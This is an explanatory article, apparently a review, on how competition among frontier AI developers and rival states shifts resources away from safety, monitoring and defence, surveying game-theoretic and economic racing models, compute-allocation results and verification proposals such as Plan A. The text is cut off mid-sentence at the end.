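# Competitive pressure to over-invest in frontier AI capabilities at the expense of monitoring and defence

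## What capability spending competes with, and when it counts as too much

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do most of this work, and governments take an interest because advanced AI may bring military and economic power. Both companies and states have a motive to race, which means developing as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get there first. The opposite policy, pacing, means deliberately developing more slowly than the technology allows so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

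Racing uses money, scarce specialists' time, and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems). The sums can be large even for a state. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (Katzke and Futerman 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). The original Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP in 1944, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*.

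Critics of the competition to build frontier AI argue that it draws resources into making systems more capable and leaves too little for making them safe, watching rivals and limiting damage. Whether they are right depends partly on what one compares capability spending with.

### Five uses for the same resources

Capability research is the design and training of more powerful systems. Serving customers means running finished models for the people who pay for them. It needs many of the same chips as research, so the two compete, but it brings in revenue to buy more chips. Safety research is work to make systems function as intended and behave as people want.

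Monitoring means observing what an AI developer or a rival state is doing, with or without its consent, for instance by photographing a data centre under construction from a satellite. Verification means using such observations to judge whether a party is keeping a stated commitment, such as a promise not to build data centres above a certain size. Defensive measures reduce the harm an attack or accident can do. They include securing a model against theft, patching software that an attacker could exploit, and preparing hospitals for an outbreak.

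These categories overlap. Safety research can improve a product, and a company that secures its models also protects its lead. The worry about competition still applies when safety work adds some speed, as long as the next dollar or chip would add more elsewhere.

### Why safety, monitoring and defence lose out

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain how competition can lead companies to cut safety spending. A profit-seeking company funds safety only up to the point where the next dollar would earn more elsewhere. If coming first is much more profitable than coming second, spending on speed earns more, so the company moves money away from testing and review. Its rivals can then expect to place lower, which gives them a reason to cut as well.

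Being first can give a company patents or secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and earlier access to scarce chips, data and researchers. But Askell and colleagues caution that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in many markets they have done better than the pioneers. Their analysis covers the pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. It doesn't require the race to have an end, because companies that only want to stay ahead of each other have the same incentive for as long as the gap between them is small.

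A developer also keeps the profit from an early release while other people bear part of the risk, much as a car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer. Courts can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes, but it cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so in the worst disasters it would lose less than the world does. The hazard externality is the part of the shared risk that one developer's speed creates and others bear.

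Benefits spill over to others in the same way. If a laboratory publishes a better method of controlling AI systems, its rivals' customers become safer too, but the laboratory earns nothing from that. A patch for widely used software also protects competitors who did not help write it. Each party wants the work done but would prefer that someone else pay for it.

Then there is the trouble that success in this work leaves so little to see. After a quiet year, a manager cannot easily tell whether the defences worked or nobody attacked. Customers cannot inspect the safety of a complex model, and its makers often cannot measure it well either, as Askell and colleagues point out, so buyers have little basis for paying more for the safer product. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a related result in a theoretical model. In it, the cost of getting a machine to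 do a task keeps falling, while the cost of having a person check the result stays tied to human time. As the gap widens, companies find it profitable to deploy work that nobody has checked, and risk builds up out of sight. (By "verification" they mean people checking what AI systems produce, which has nothing to do with treaties.)

These pressures affect some of the activities that compete with capability spending more than others. A state that photographs a rival's data centres can keep the pictures to itself, so it loses less of the benefit to others than a developer that publishes safety research. The pressures also do not always lead companies to neglect safety. Drug companies gain by reaching the market early too, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies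 pay for more of the harm they cause. Companies also employ people who care about what their products do. Askell and colleagues treat firms as purely profit-seeking to examine a worst case, but say they do not find that assumption plausible.

### Too much compared with what?

Over-investment, in its main sense, means spending so much on capability that all the competitors would sign an enforceable agreement to spend less. States can over-invest in this way even if none of them plans a conquest. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that arm over successive periods. Arming to deter makes the status quo worth less to the state that pays for the arms, and this creates a feedback loop in which each side's arms raise the other's need for them. The states can agree to limit their arms, but only as far as the danger of attack permits.

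Society's benchmark is different because it counts people who have no say in the competitors' decisions. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war. Ending it would make all the sellers better off and their customers worse off. In AI, developers might jointly prefer a slower and more profitable pace that delays useful products. They might also agree on a level of risk that the public would reject. An agreement among competitors can therefore end over-investment in the main sense and still leave society with too little or too much capability.

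A third standard, for a single state, is what its security requires. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a military build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself and its other vital interests. If it is, the state should arm, even at some risk of provoking war. A build-up that is "poorly matched" to the state's security environment makes the state less safe, and Glaser calls this suboptimal arming. Which case applies depends on how easily the state can defend itself, as well as on its wealth and power.

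Two states may each be right to arm, given that the other is arming, even though both would gladly sign a treaty that stopped them. Such a build-up passes Glaser's test but fails the test of joint choice. Suboptimal arming is more like a mistake, and better information can correct it without a treaty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, citing the researcher Missy Cummings, applies this idea to AI, arguing that advances are relatively easy to fake and that a convincing pretence could lead other countries to spend heavily on copying something that does not exist. Monitoring is therefore useful even when no country has made a commitment that needs verifying.

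This all concerns total spending, which is a separate issue from how the money is divided. Suppose a developer spends 95 on capability and 5 on safety, monitoring and defence combined, then doubles both under competitive pressure, to 190 and 10. The shares are unchanged, but if the dangers have grown faster than the budget, 10 may protect less well than 5 did before. Another developer might spend a reasonable total and divide it badly.

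The remedies also differ. Pacing lowers total spending on AI, or at least slows its growth. A minimum standard for safety work raises the share spent on safety and leaves companies free to compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety without giving up competition in research. The share of its budget that a company spends on safety, whether small or large, does not show whether its total spending on AI is too high.

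### Two payoff tables

Game theory can help show whether competitors could escape a race. Suppose states A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain themselves or race. In the tables, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are illustrative and not based on measurements.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the rival does:

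| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing instead of 10, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 10 if both held back.

A trust dilemma changes a single number, the reward for racing alone, which falls from 12 to 2. The payoffs are those that Katzke and Futerman use:

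| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to restrain itself if B does, and races only if B races. Both sides restraining and both sides racing are stable outcomes, because neither side gains by changing course alone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the same structure using Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch the stag and eat well. But a hunter who suspects that another will run after a rabbit does better to chase one himself, so the hunt can fail even if nobody is greedy.

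Monitoring can reduce that suspicion. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will show restraint. In the trust dilemma, A expects 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Even imperfect inspections or satellites are enough if they raise A's confidence above that point. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 10*p* from restraint and 12*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so racing is better whatever the value of *p*, even if A is certain that B is holding back.

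In a trust dilemma, how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends heavily on what happens if it holds back alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. That follows from their payoff table, where a state that holds back alone gets 0, only slightly worse than the 1 it gets from a mutual race. If that 0 were −80, to represent falling under a rival's military domination, the required confidence would rise from 11 to 91 percent. If a mutual race were also worth −80, any level of confidence would be enough. Their argument therefore depends on whether losing the race would be much worse than a mutual race. Jervis, writing about arms in general, thought that fear of exploitation drives states' mutual suspicion more strongly than anything else.

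Monitoring can help in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if detection has consequences. If a state caught racing alone faces a penalty, and the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty exceeds 2, racing alone is worth less than 10 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. With a penalty of 4, detection must be more likely than not. Repetition has a similar effect. If B responds to any observed breach by racing in every later round, A gains 2 in the round in which it cheats and loses 9 in each round that follows. Restraint is then the better choice for A as long as the chance of a further round stays above roughly 18 percent. Both remedies need monitoring because B cannot respond to a breach it does not see.

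They may be hard to apply to frontier AI. Askell and colleagues note that if progress is very fast, development could resemble a single round of competition more than a long series. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to their survival.

People disagree about which table describes the actual contest. Katzke and Futerman are writing about artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. They grant, without defending, the usual premises for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that on those premises even the leader risks an attack by frightened rivals, loss of control over its own system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home, which is why the cell holds a 2 instead of a 12. A government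 that thinks the control problem is easy, or that its rivals would not dare to attack, will put a different number there.

States' motives also matter. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard prescription for greedy states is deterrence, but a rival's military build-up may frighten insecure states into arming further. Reassurance through monitoring suits these states. Even perfect inspection, as Jervis observes, cannot guarantee what a state will want later, but it can give warning.

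### Deterrence and the price of defence

The penalty for racing is a form of deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening retaliation, as the prospect of prison deters a car thief. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a parked car whose owner has fitted theft-prevention devices, which give a thief a reason to look for an easier target.

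Deterrence by punishment can seem cheaper than deterrence by denial. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons may deter a much richer and stronger adversary without matching its spending, as GW Research (2012) explains in an account of Glaser's work. But if the threat of retaliation fails to prevent an attack, it provides no defence against it. Because both methods draw on the same military budget, *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) treats the choice between them as an allocation problem.

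Planners judge the cost of denial partly by the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much the defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending. For missile defence, *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense* defines it as the defender's cost of destroying one missile divided by the attacker's cost of adding one. If an interceptor that reliably stops a missile costs $3 million and another missile costs $1 million, the ratio is 3, and an attacker with the same budget can exhaust the defender by building more missiles. If the ratio is below 1, the defender has the advantage. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects to treating the ratio as the decisive test because it leaves out the value of what the missile would have hit. A $3 million interceptor that saves a city is worth its price, however little the missile cost.

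## Models of competing firms: how a race moves resources from safety to speed

In a payoff table, each side can only race or hold back. Formal models of firms let each company choose how much to spend on speed, as real companies do. They also show what the pressure to race depends on, such as the number of firms or how much they know about one another.

### Capability minus safety

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes the model this way. Each firm has a capability *c*, representing how fast its talent and money would let it develop transformative AI without precautions. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is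 1 minus the winner's *s*, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

Each firm gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is "enmity", and 0 if there is a disaster. Losing to a rival is 40 percent as bad as a disaster if *e* is 0.4, and just as bad if *e* is 1.

Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. It prefers defeat as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4 instead,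 the chance falls to 50 percent.

Adding firms raises the risk because the gap between the top two tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the model's average risk is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* firms, which is 67 percent for two firms and 83 percent for five. Halving the enmity lowers those figures to 42 and 67 percent.

Bova and colleagues use this dependence on enmity to argue for a windfall clause, in which firms promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner must donate half its prize to causes that every firm values as highly as its own profits, enmity halves, and two firms that started at 67 percent end up at 42 percent. The firms choose to spend more on safety because losing the race is less bad for them.

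Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the average risk can rise when firms learn where they stand in the race, because two firms that discover they are almost level have a strong reason to cut a little more safety. Monitoring can therefore do harm if it reveals who is ahead, though it may help if it shows whether a rival has kept a promise.

The model's results depend on two assumptions. Each unit of safety a firm adds reduces its speed by one unit, and every firm decides only once, so none can respond when a rival reduces safety.

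### More firms, and racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas the 2016 model takes each firm's capability as given. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Improving safety lowers the probability of what the paper calls doom, but delays AGI.

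In this model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This is the most direct argument among the 2026 models that competition takes resources away from safety, because only the division of the pool changes.

They also find a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff, yet the firms race anyway. As an invented example, suppose that winning is worth 100 if the system turns out safe, that every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and that the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, which is −20. A firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −90, because it would still be hit by the catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account of the research by UChicago Harris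 (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, where two of the three economists work.

This is over-investment in the main sense. Bueno de Mesquita points out that it gives company heads a selfish reason to call for rules that bind both them and their rivals, even while they keep spending.

The reasoning assumes that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it, and that one firm's exit would make little difference to the danger. The second assumption is more plausible with ten firms than with two, because if one of two firms left, the other would have no competitor to race.

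Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving firms more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources raise the risk when there are more firms than this, but may lower it when there are fewer, because each firm can then use some of them for safety. A tax on chips or a cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. UChicago Harris reports that Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, because it could make private developers more cautious.

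### When firms can see each other slow down

The firms in both models decide only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap between capability and threshold widens.

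A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves to stay level with the safety threshold, profits grow at *g*(α − β), where *g* is the speed of safety as a fraction of top speed. Both firms do better by pacing than by racing when the hazard is greater than the growth they give up, (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard varies with distance from the threshold, an "effective" hazard replaces it in this comparison. For example, if profits grow 6 percent a year in a race and safety moves at half of top speed, pacing lowers growth to 3 percent, so both firms gain from it once the hazard exceeds 3 percent a year.

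Below that level, two firms starting at the threshold would rather race together than pace together, even if they could make a binding agreement, so their race is not over-investment in the main sense. The public may still object, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society.

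They look mainly for equilibria in which a firm's choice depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. When the hazard is low, no such equilibrium keeps two level firms at the threshold permanently. At an intermediate hazard, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the trust dilemma. At a high hazard, only pacing is stable, because a leading firm does better to wait than to add to the danger.

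Faster progress in safety, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But faster safety progress cannot guarantee it, because when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

These results assume that each firm sees what the other does, but companies use systems internally before they release them. When Fudenberg and Koh change the model so that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises by itself, without either firm paying for it. It therefore covers how fast firms develop AI, but not whether they would fund the safety research.

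*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a related model to study how delay and distrust affect restraint. In this version, a firm that stops can never restart, and danger comes only from developing new technology, not from existing systems. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point at which the percentage gain in profit from advancing, with the rival's technology held fixed, no longer exceeds the hazard. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and then have no reason to continue. The race also goes at least as far as a monopolist would take the technology.

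If a firm takes a long time to detect that its rival has stopped, stopping first does the rival little good, and there are equilibria in which both firms continue past the upper limit until disaster. With faster detection, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. Under certain conditions on payoffs, the expected overshoot past the upper limit is at most proportional to the average detection delay.

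Distrust has a similar effect. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both an immediate stop and a race to disaster are possible. High trust makes an endless race between two rational firms unlikely. Better monitoring does not always help. At moderate trust, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped if detection is faster, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

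### From 18 months to 69

None of this shows how large the effect might be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns numbers to a race among three companies. The paper is unreviewed, and Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra and write the code, under Gan's direction. The paper's two best-known inputs, a period of 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates. They come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

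The 18 months are a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Catastrophe means loss of control over AI. Some of the danger comes from each month a system of a given capability is in use, and some from each step to a stronger system. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both kinds of danger, so a slower company reaches each dangerous level with more safety knowledge but spends longer there.

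Each company chooses one constant share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. In this model, then, a faster race takes compute from customers and leaves the safety share untouched. A company's payoff is

*e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*)

The first factor is the probability that no company causes a catastrophe, where *H* is the industry's total hazard over the period. The second discounts the payoff according to the company's arrival date, *T*. The last is the value of the business, *B*, plus *p*Π, where Π is the prize for commercial leadership and *p* is the probability of winning it. Arriving earlier raises *p*. With Gan's numbers, a company that arrives a year before both of its rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

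Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The 18-month race is therefore an input to the model. The output is that the period lasts 69 months under a common rule, which sets one research share for all three companies to maximise their joint payoff.

The calculation uses a formula for arrival dates. If compute doubles every six months and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, then a company with research share *x* arrives after

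*T*(*x*) = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/*x*)) months.

The 1.83 comes from the 18-month case, since 2^(18/12) − 1 is 1.83. If a company halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent, the square root becomes 1.41. Multiplying by 1.83 and adding 1 gives 3.59, whose base-2 logarithm is 1.84, so the company arrives after 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays the company by only 4.1 months because the slower company does more of its work later, when it has more compute.

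Under the common rule, the share falls to 0.06 percent, less than an eight-hundredth of its racing level, and the same formula gives 69 months. This result assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout. By month 69 there would be about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, and 0.06 percent of it would be more than three times what a racing company used for research in its first month. Gan acknowledges that compute in the model grows regardless of what the companies do. An industry that had almost stopped capability research might well buy fewer chips.

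The table shows Gan's main cases, all with a 5 percent safety share. The arrival-date formula supplies the length of the third case.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
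| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 12-month limit reflects the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival needs about a year to catch up. Under this limit, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent with the common rule, so most of the improvement in the fourth row depends on having years to spare.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

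The racing companies depart from the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds to the industry (the hazard externality).

Gan compares them by how much a month's delay must lower the total hazard to be worth accepting. Under the common rule, it must lower the hazard by 0.25 percent (a reduction of 0.0025 in *H*), which is the monthly discount rate. A company that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much, 0.75 percent. The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points, so a racing company needs about 8.3 percent, some 33 times the figure under the common rule. Gan chose the contest's strength to produce the assumed race, however, so the 7.5 points do not measure real competition.

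The contest's share of the added risk depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total drop to its level under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 percent, so removing the contest second accounts for only 39 percent of the total drop. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take far more risk for the same prize.

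The contest matters less if the danger is lower. Gan also fits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then explains 69 percent of the distance if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains the larger part.

The number of companies matters in Gan's model too. With the same contest, two racing companies put 11 percent of compute into research and face a 53 percent risk, while four put in 95 percent, the maximum the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find an effect in the same direction, but their experiment differs because each of Gan's companies keeps its own compute when another enters. If each company's frontier also adds a fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as companies join, although total risk still rises in the cases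 Gan calculates.

### A larger safety share or a limit on speed

In Gan's model, requiring all companies to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety research instead of 5, without limiting their speed, lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. Safety research makes speed less dangerous, so racing companies respond by raising the share of compute they spend on capabilities research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on capabilities research, the risk falls to 4.1 percent.

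Companies also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If the research yields 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would drop from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept their speed, but it drops only to 66 percent because they race faster. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain in safety.

If only a short delay is possible, the two policies are closer than Gan's comparison of 53.6 and 4.1 percent suggests, because that comparison lets the common rule stretch development over several years. With a 5 percent safety share and a delay of at most 12 months, the rule reaches 47 percent, not far below what the larger safety share achieves alone. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, and concludes that the accord would not slow the race because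 it leaves companies free to choose their speed.

Restraint by one company reduces the risk much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the others slow from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same cut would achieve if it applied to all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm would lead its rivals to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of the business, and by speeding up if it is smaller. The baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two.

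In the ideal case, where every company publishes its capability findings immediately, open source slows the race as much as the common rule does. No company can then get ahead, so none gains an advantage from speed. Each company's research also moves every company closer to danger. A company that does a third of the research therefore adds a third of the hazard and gets only a third of the benefit of earlier arrival, so it weighs the two as the whole industry would. Delaying publication or keeping some research private would restore part of the head start. The model leaves out foreign rivals, which could also read the findings. It also leaves out criminals who might misuse published methods, since the only catastrophe Gan considers is loss of control.

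### Where Gan's results break down

Delay reduces risk in the model only because people learn about safety as time passes. Gan bases the learning rate on another judgment from the AI Futures Project's example, that strict safety regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treats that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. Without this learning, slowing down would only prolong a company's exposure to danger, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not make them. The 69-month figure therefore depends on the assumption that an extra year would teach researchers much about controlling AI.

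The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls in fewer months, so hurrying avoids more exposure, and no strength of contest makes a 50 percent research share a stable choice. At the contest's original strength, companies race at the maximum instead. The fit also fails if the risk after the pause is above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from time spent at each level rather than from the steps between levels.

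At the low end, the fit fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push companies past a 50 percent research share without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan reasons that the probability in the model should be higher because the surveys do not assume a fast takeoff. Still, a reader who accepts something near the survey figures cannot use the model to attribute the race to the prize.

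### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an unreviewed companion paper, examines whether a larger safety share should come from customers or from capability research. It considers a single company under a regulator, with the same 18 months and 75 percent risk. The company starts with 50 percent for research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. The regulator may reduce the services customers would have received during the takeoff period by up to 11.5 percent, and may delay any stage of development by up to 12 months.

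If the extra compute for safety comes from the share that serves customers, every capability still arrives on its original date. Spent at a constant rate, the budget would raise the safety share to 14.8 percent of compute and leave 35.2 percent for customers. Taking the compute from capability research instead reduces hazard by 25 percent more per unit moved, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each capability level is reached. But it also delays the end of the takeoff period, when better systems arrive and the compute used for capability research becomes available for other uses.

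Whether it is better to take compute from research or from customers depends on how much of that freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it immediately, postponement causes a large loss of service. Taking compute from research then cuts the total hazard by 0.062 per unit of lost service, compared with 0.084 for taking it directly from customers. If they can use none of it, postponement causes little loss of service, and the figure for research rises to 0.111. The better choice switches when customers would receive 63.5 percent of compute after completion.

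The answer also changes if the company already devotes a large enough share of its compute to research. Above about 64 percent, research is the better source even if customers could use all the compute it frees, because a company with that much in research loses little time by giving up a small part. Gan notes that one frontier company's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 percent of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the compute should come from capability research, the reverse of the baseline answer.

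With the baseline division, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early in the period, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent. Early safety work helps more because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that comes later. Allowing compute to be taken from research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point at this budget.

The 51 percent figure depends on the regulator keeping research at no more than half of compute. In the three-company race, where nothing limits research, even a 25 percent safety share lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent. A cap that only stops companies from speeding up in response would therefore make safety spending reduce risk more, without delaying any capability.

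## Models of rival states: what monitoring and defence must cost to be worth buying

Someone has to impose Gan's common rule on the three companies. A government can do that at home, but no authority can impose such a rule on governments, and a country that slows its own companies may lose its lead to a rival that does not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower to the same takeoff model. If the leading country adopts the rule that cut research to 0.06 percent of compute, the follower overtakes it after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the end of the takeoff period, the leader must put at least 0.85 percent of compute into research. The chance that one country or the other causes a catastrophe is then 72 percent, compared with 80 percent if both race at full speed.

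A domestic safety rule can even raise global risk. In Gan's model, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent when the follower is ignored. When the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff period and lets the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

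States also care more than firms about relative capability. Two companies can both profit from a growing market, but a country that loses the power to resist coercion by another may never recover it. In Gan's model of an agreement, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and one country can gain a share of control only if the other loses the same share.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

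*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's programme to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement needs a level of access that exposes cheating without exposing too much else, and for many weapons no such level exists.

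The trade-off is harshest when a state cannot learn enough from outside and inspectors must enter sites where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of silo-based missiles with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

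AI data centres fall somewhere between the two. Their size and power use make them hard to hide, but the same chips may serve customers, train a new model and analyse intelligence. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below an agreed size might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers could also show how fast the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work.

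### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for living with this trade-off is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its compute, and all new training runs pause while the two governments negotiate.

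The agreement depends on controlling chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes how the two countries would jointly supervise the few companies that design and make AI chips. The countries would trace existing chips through sales records and the power consumption of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them. The chips would then go to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect.

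Training would resume in the early 2030s under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. Companies would have to publish how they train their models, but conversations with customers would stay private. In 2035 development would pause at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level would help work out how to control more powerful ones, and development would restart in 2040.

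The verification equipment looks cheap. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their account of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. It might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Even so, the people who proposed the plan give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

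They do not expect it to last forever either. Governments may fall out. Chips and algorithms will improve until a small, easily hidden cluster can train a dangerous system. A country may also use the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors missed, although the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

### Why a pause has a clock

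Gan's model gives a much shorter limit. The follower in it starts six months behind the leader. About 19 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from its own research and 81 percent from diffusion, or learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks, and a leader that stops has more than six months before the follower catches up.

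A simplified version shows why. Suppose the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. If *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research, the follower catches a stationary leader after

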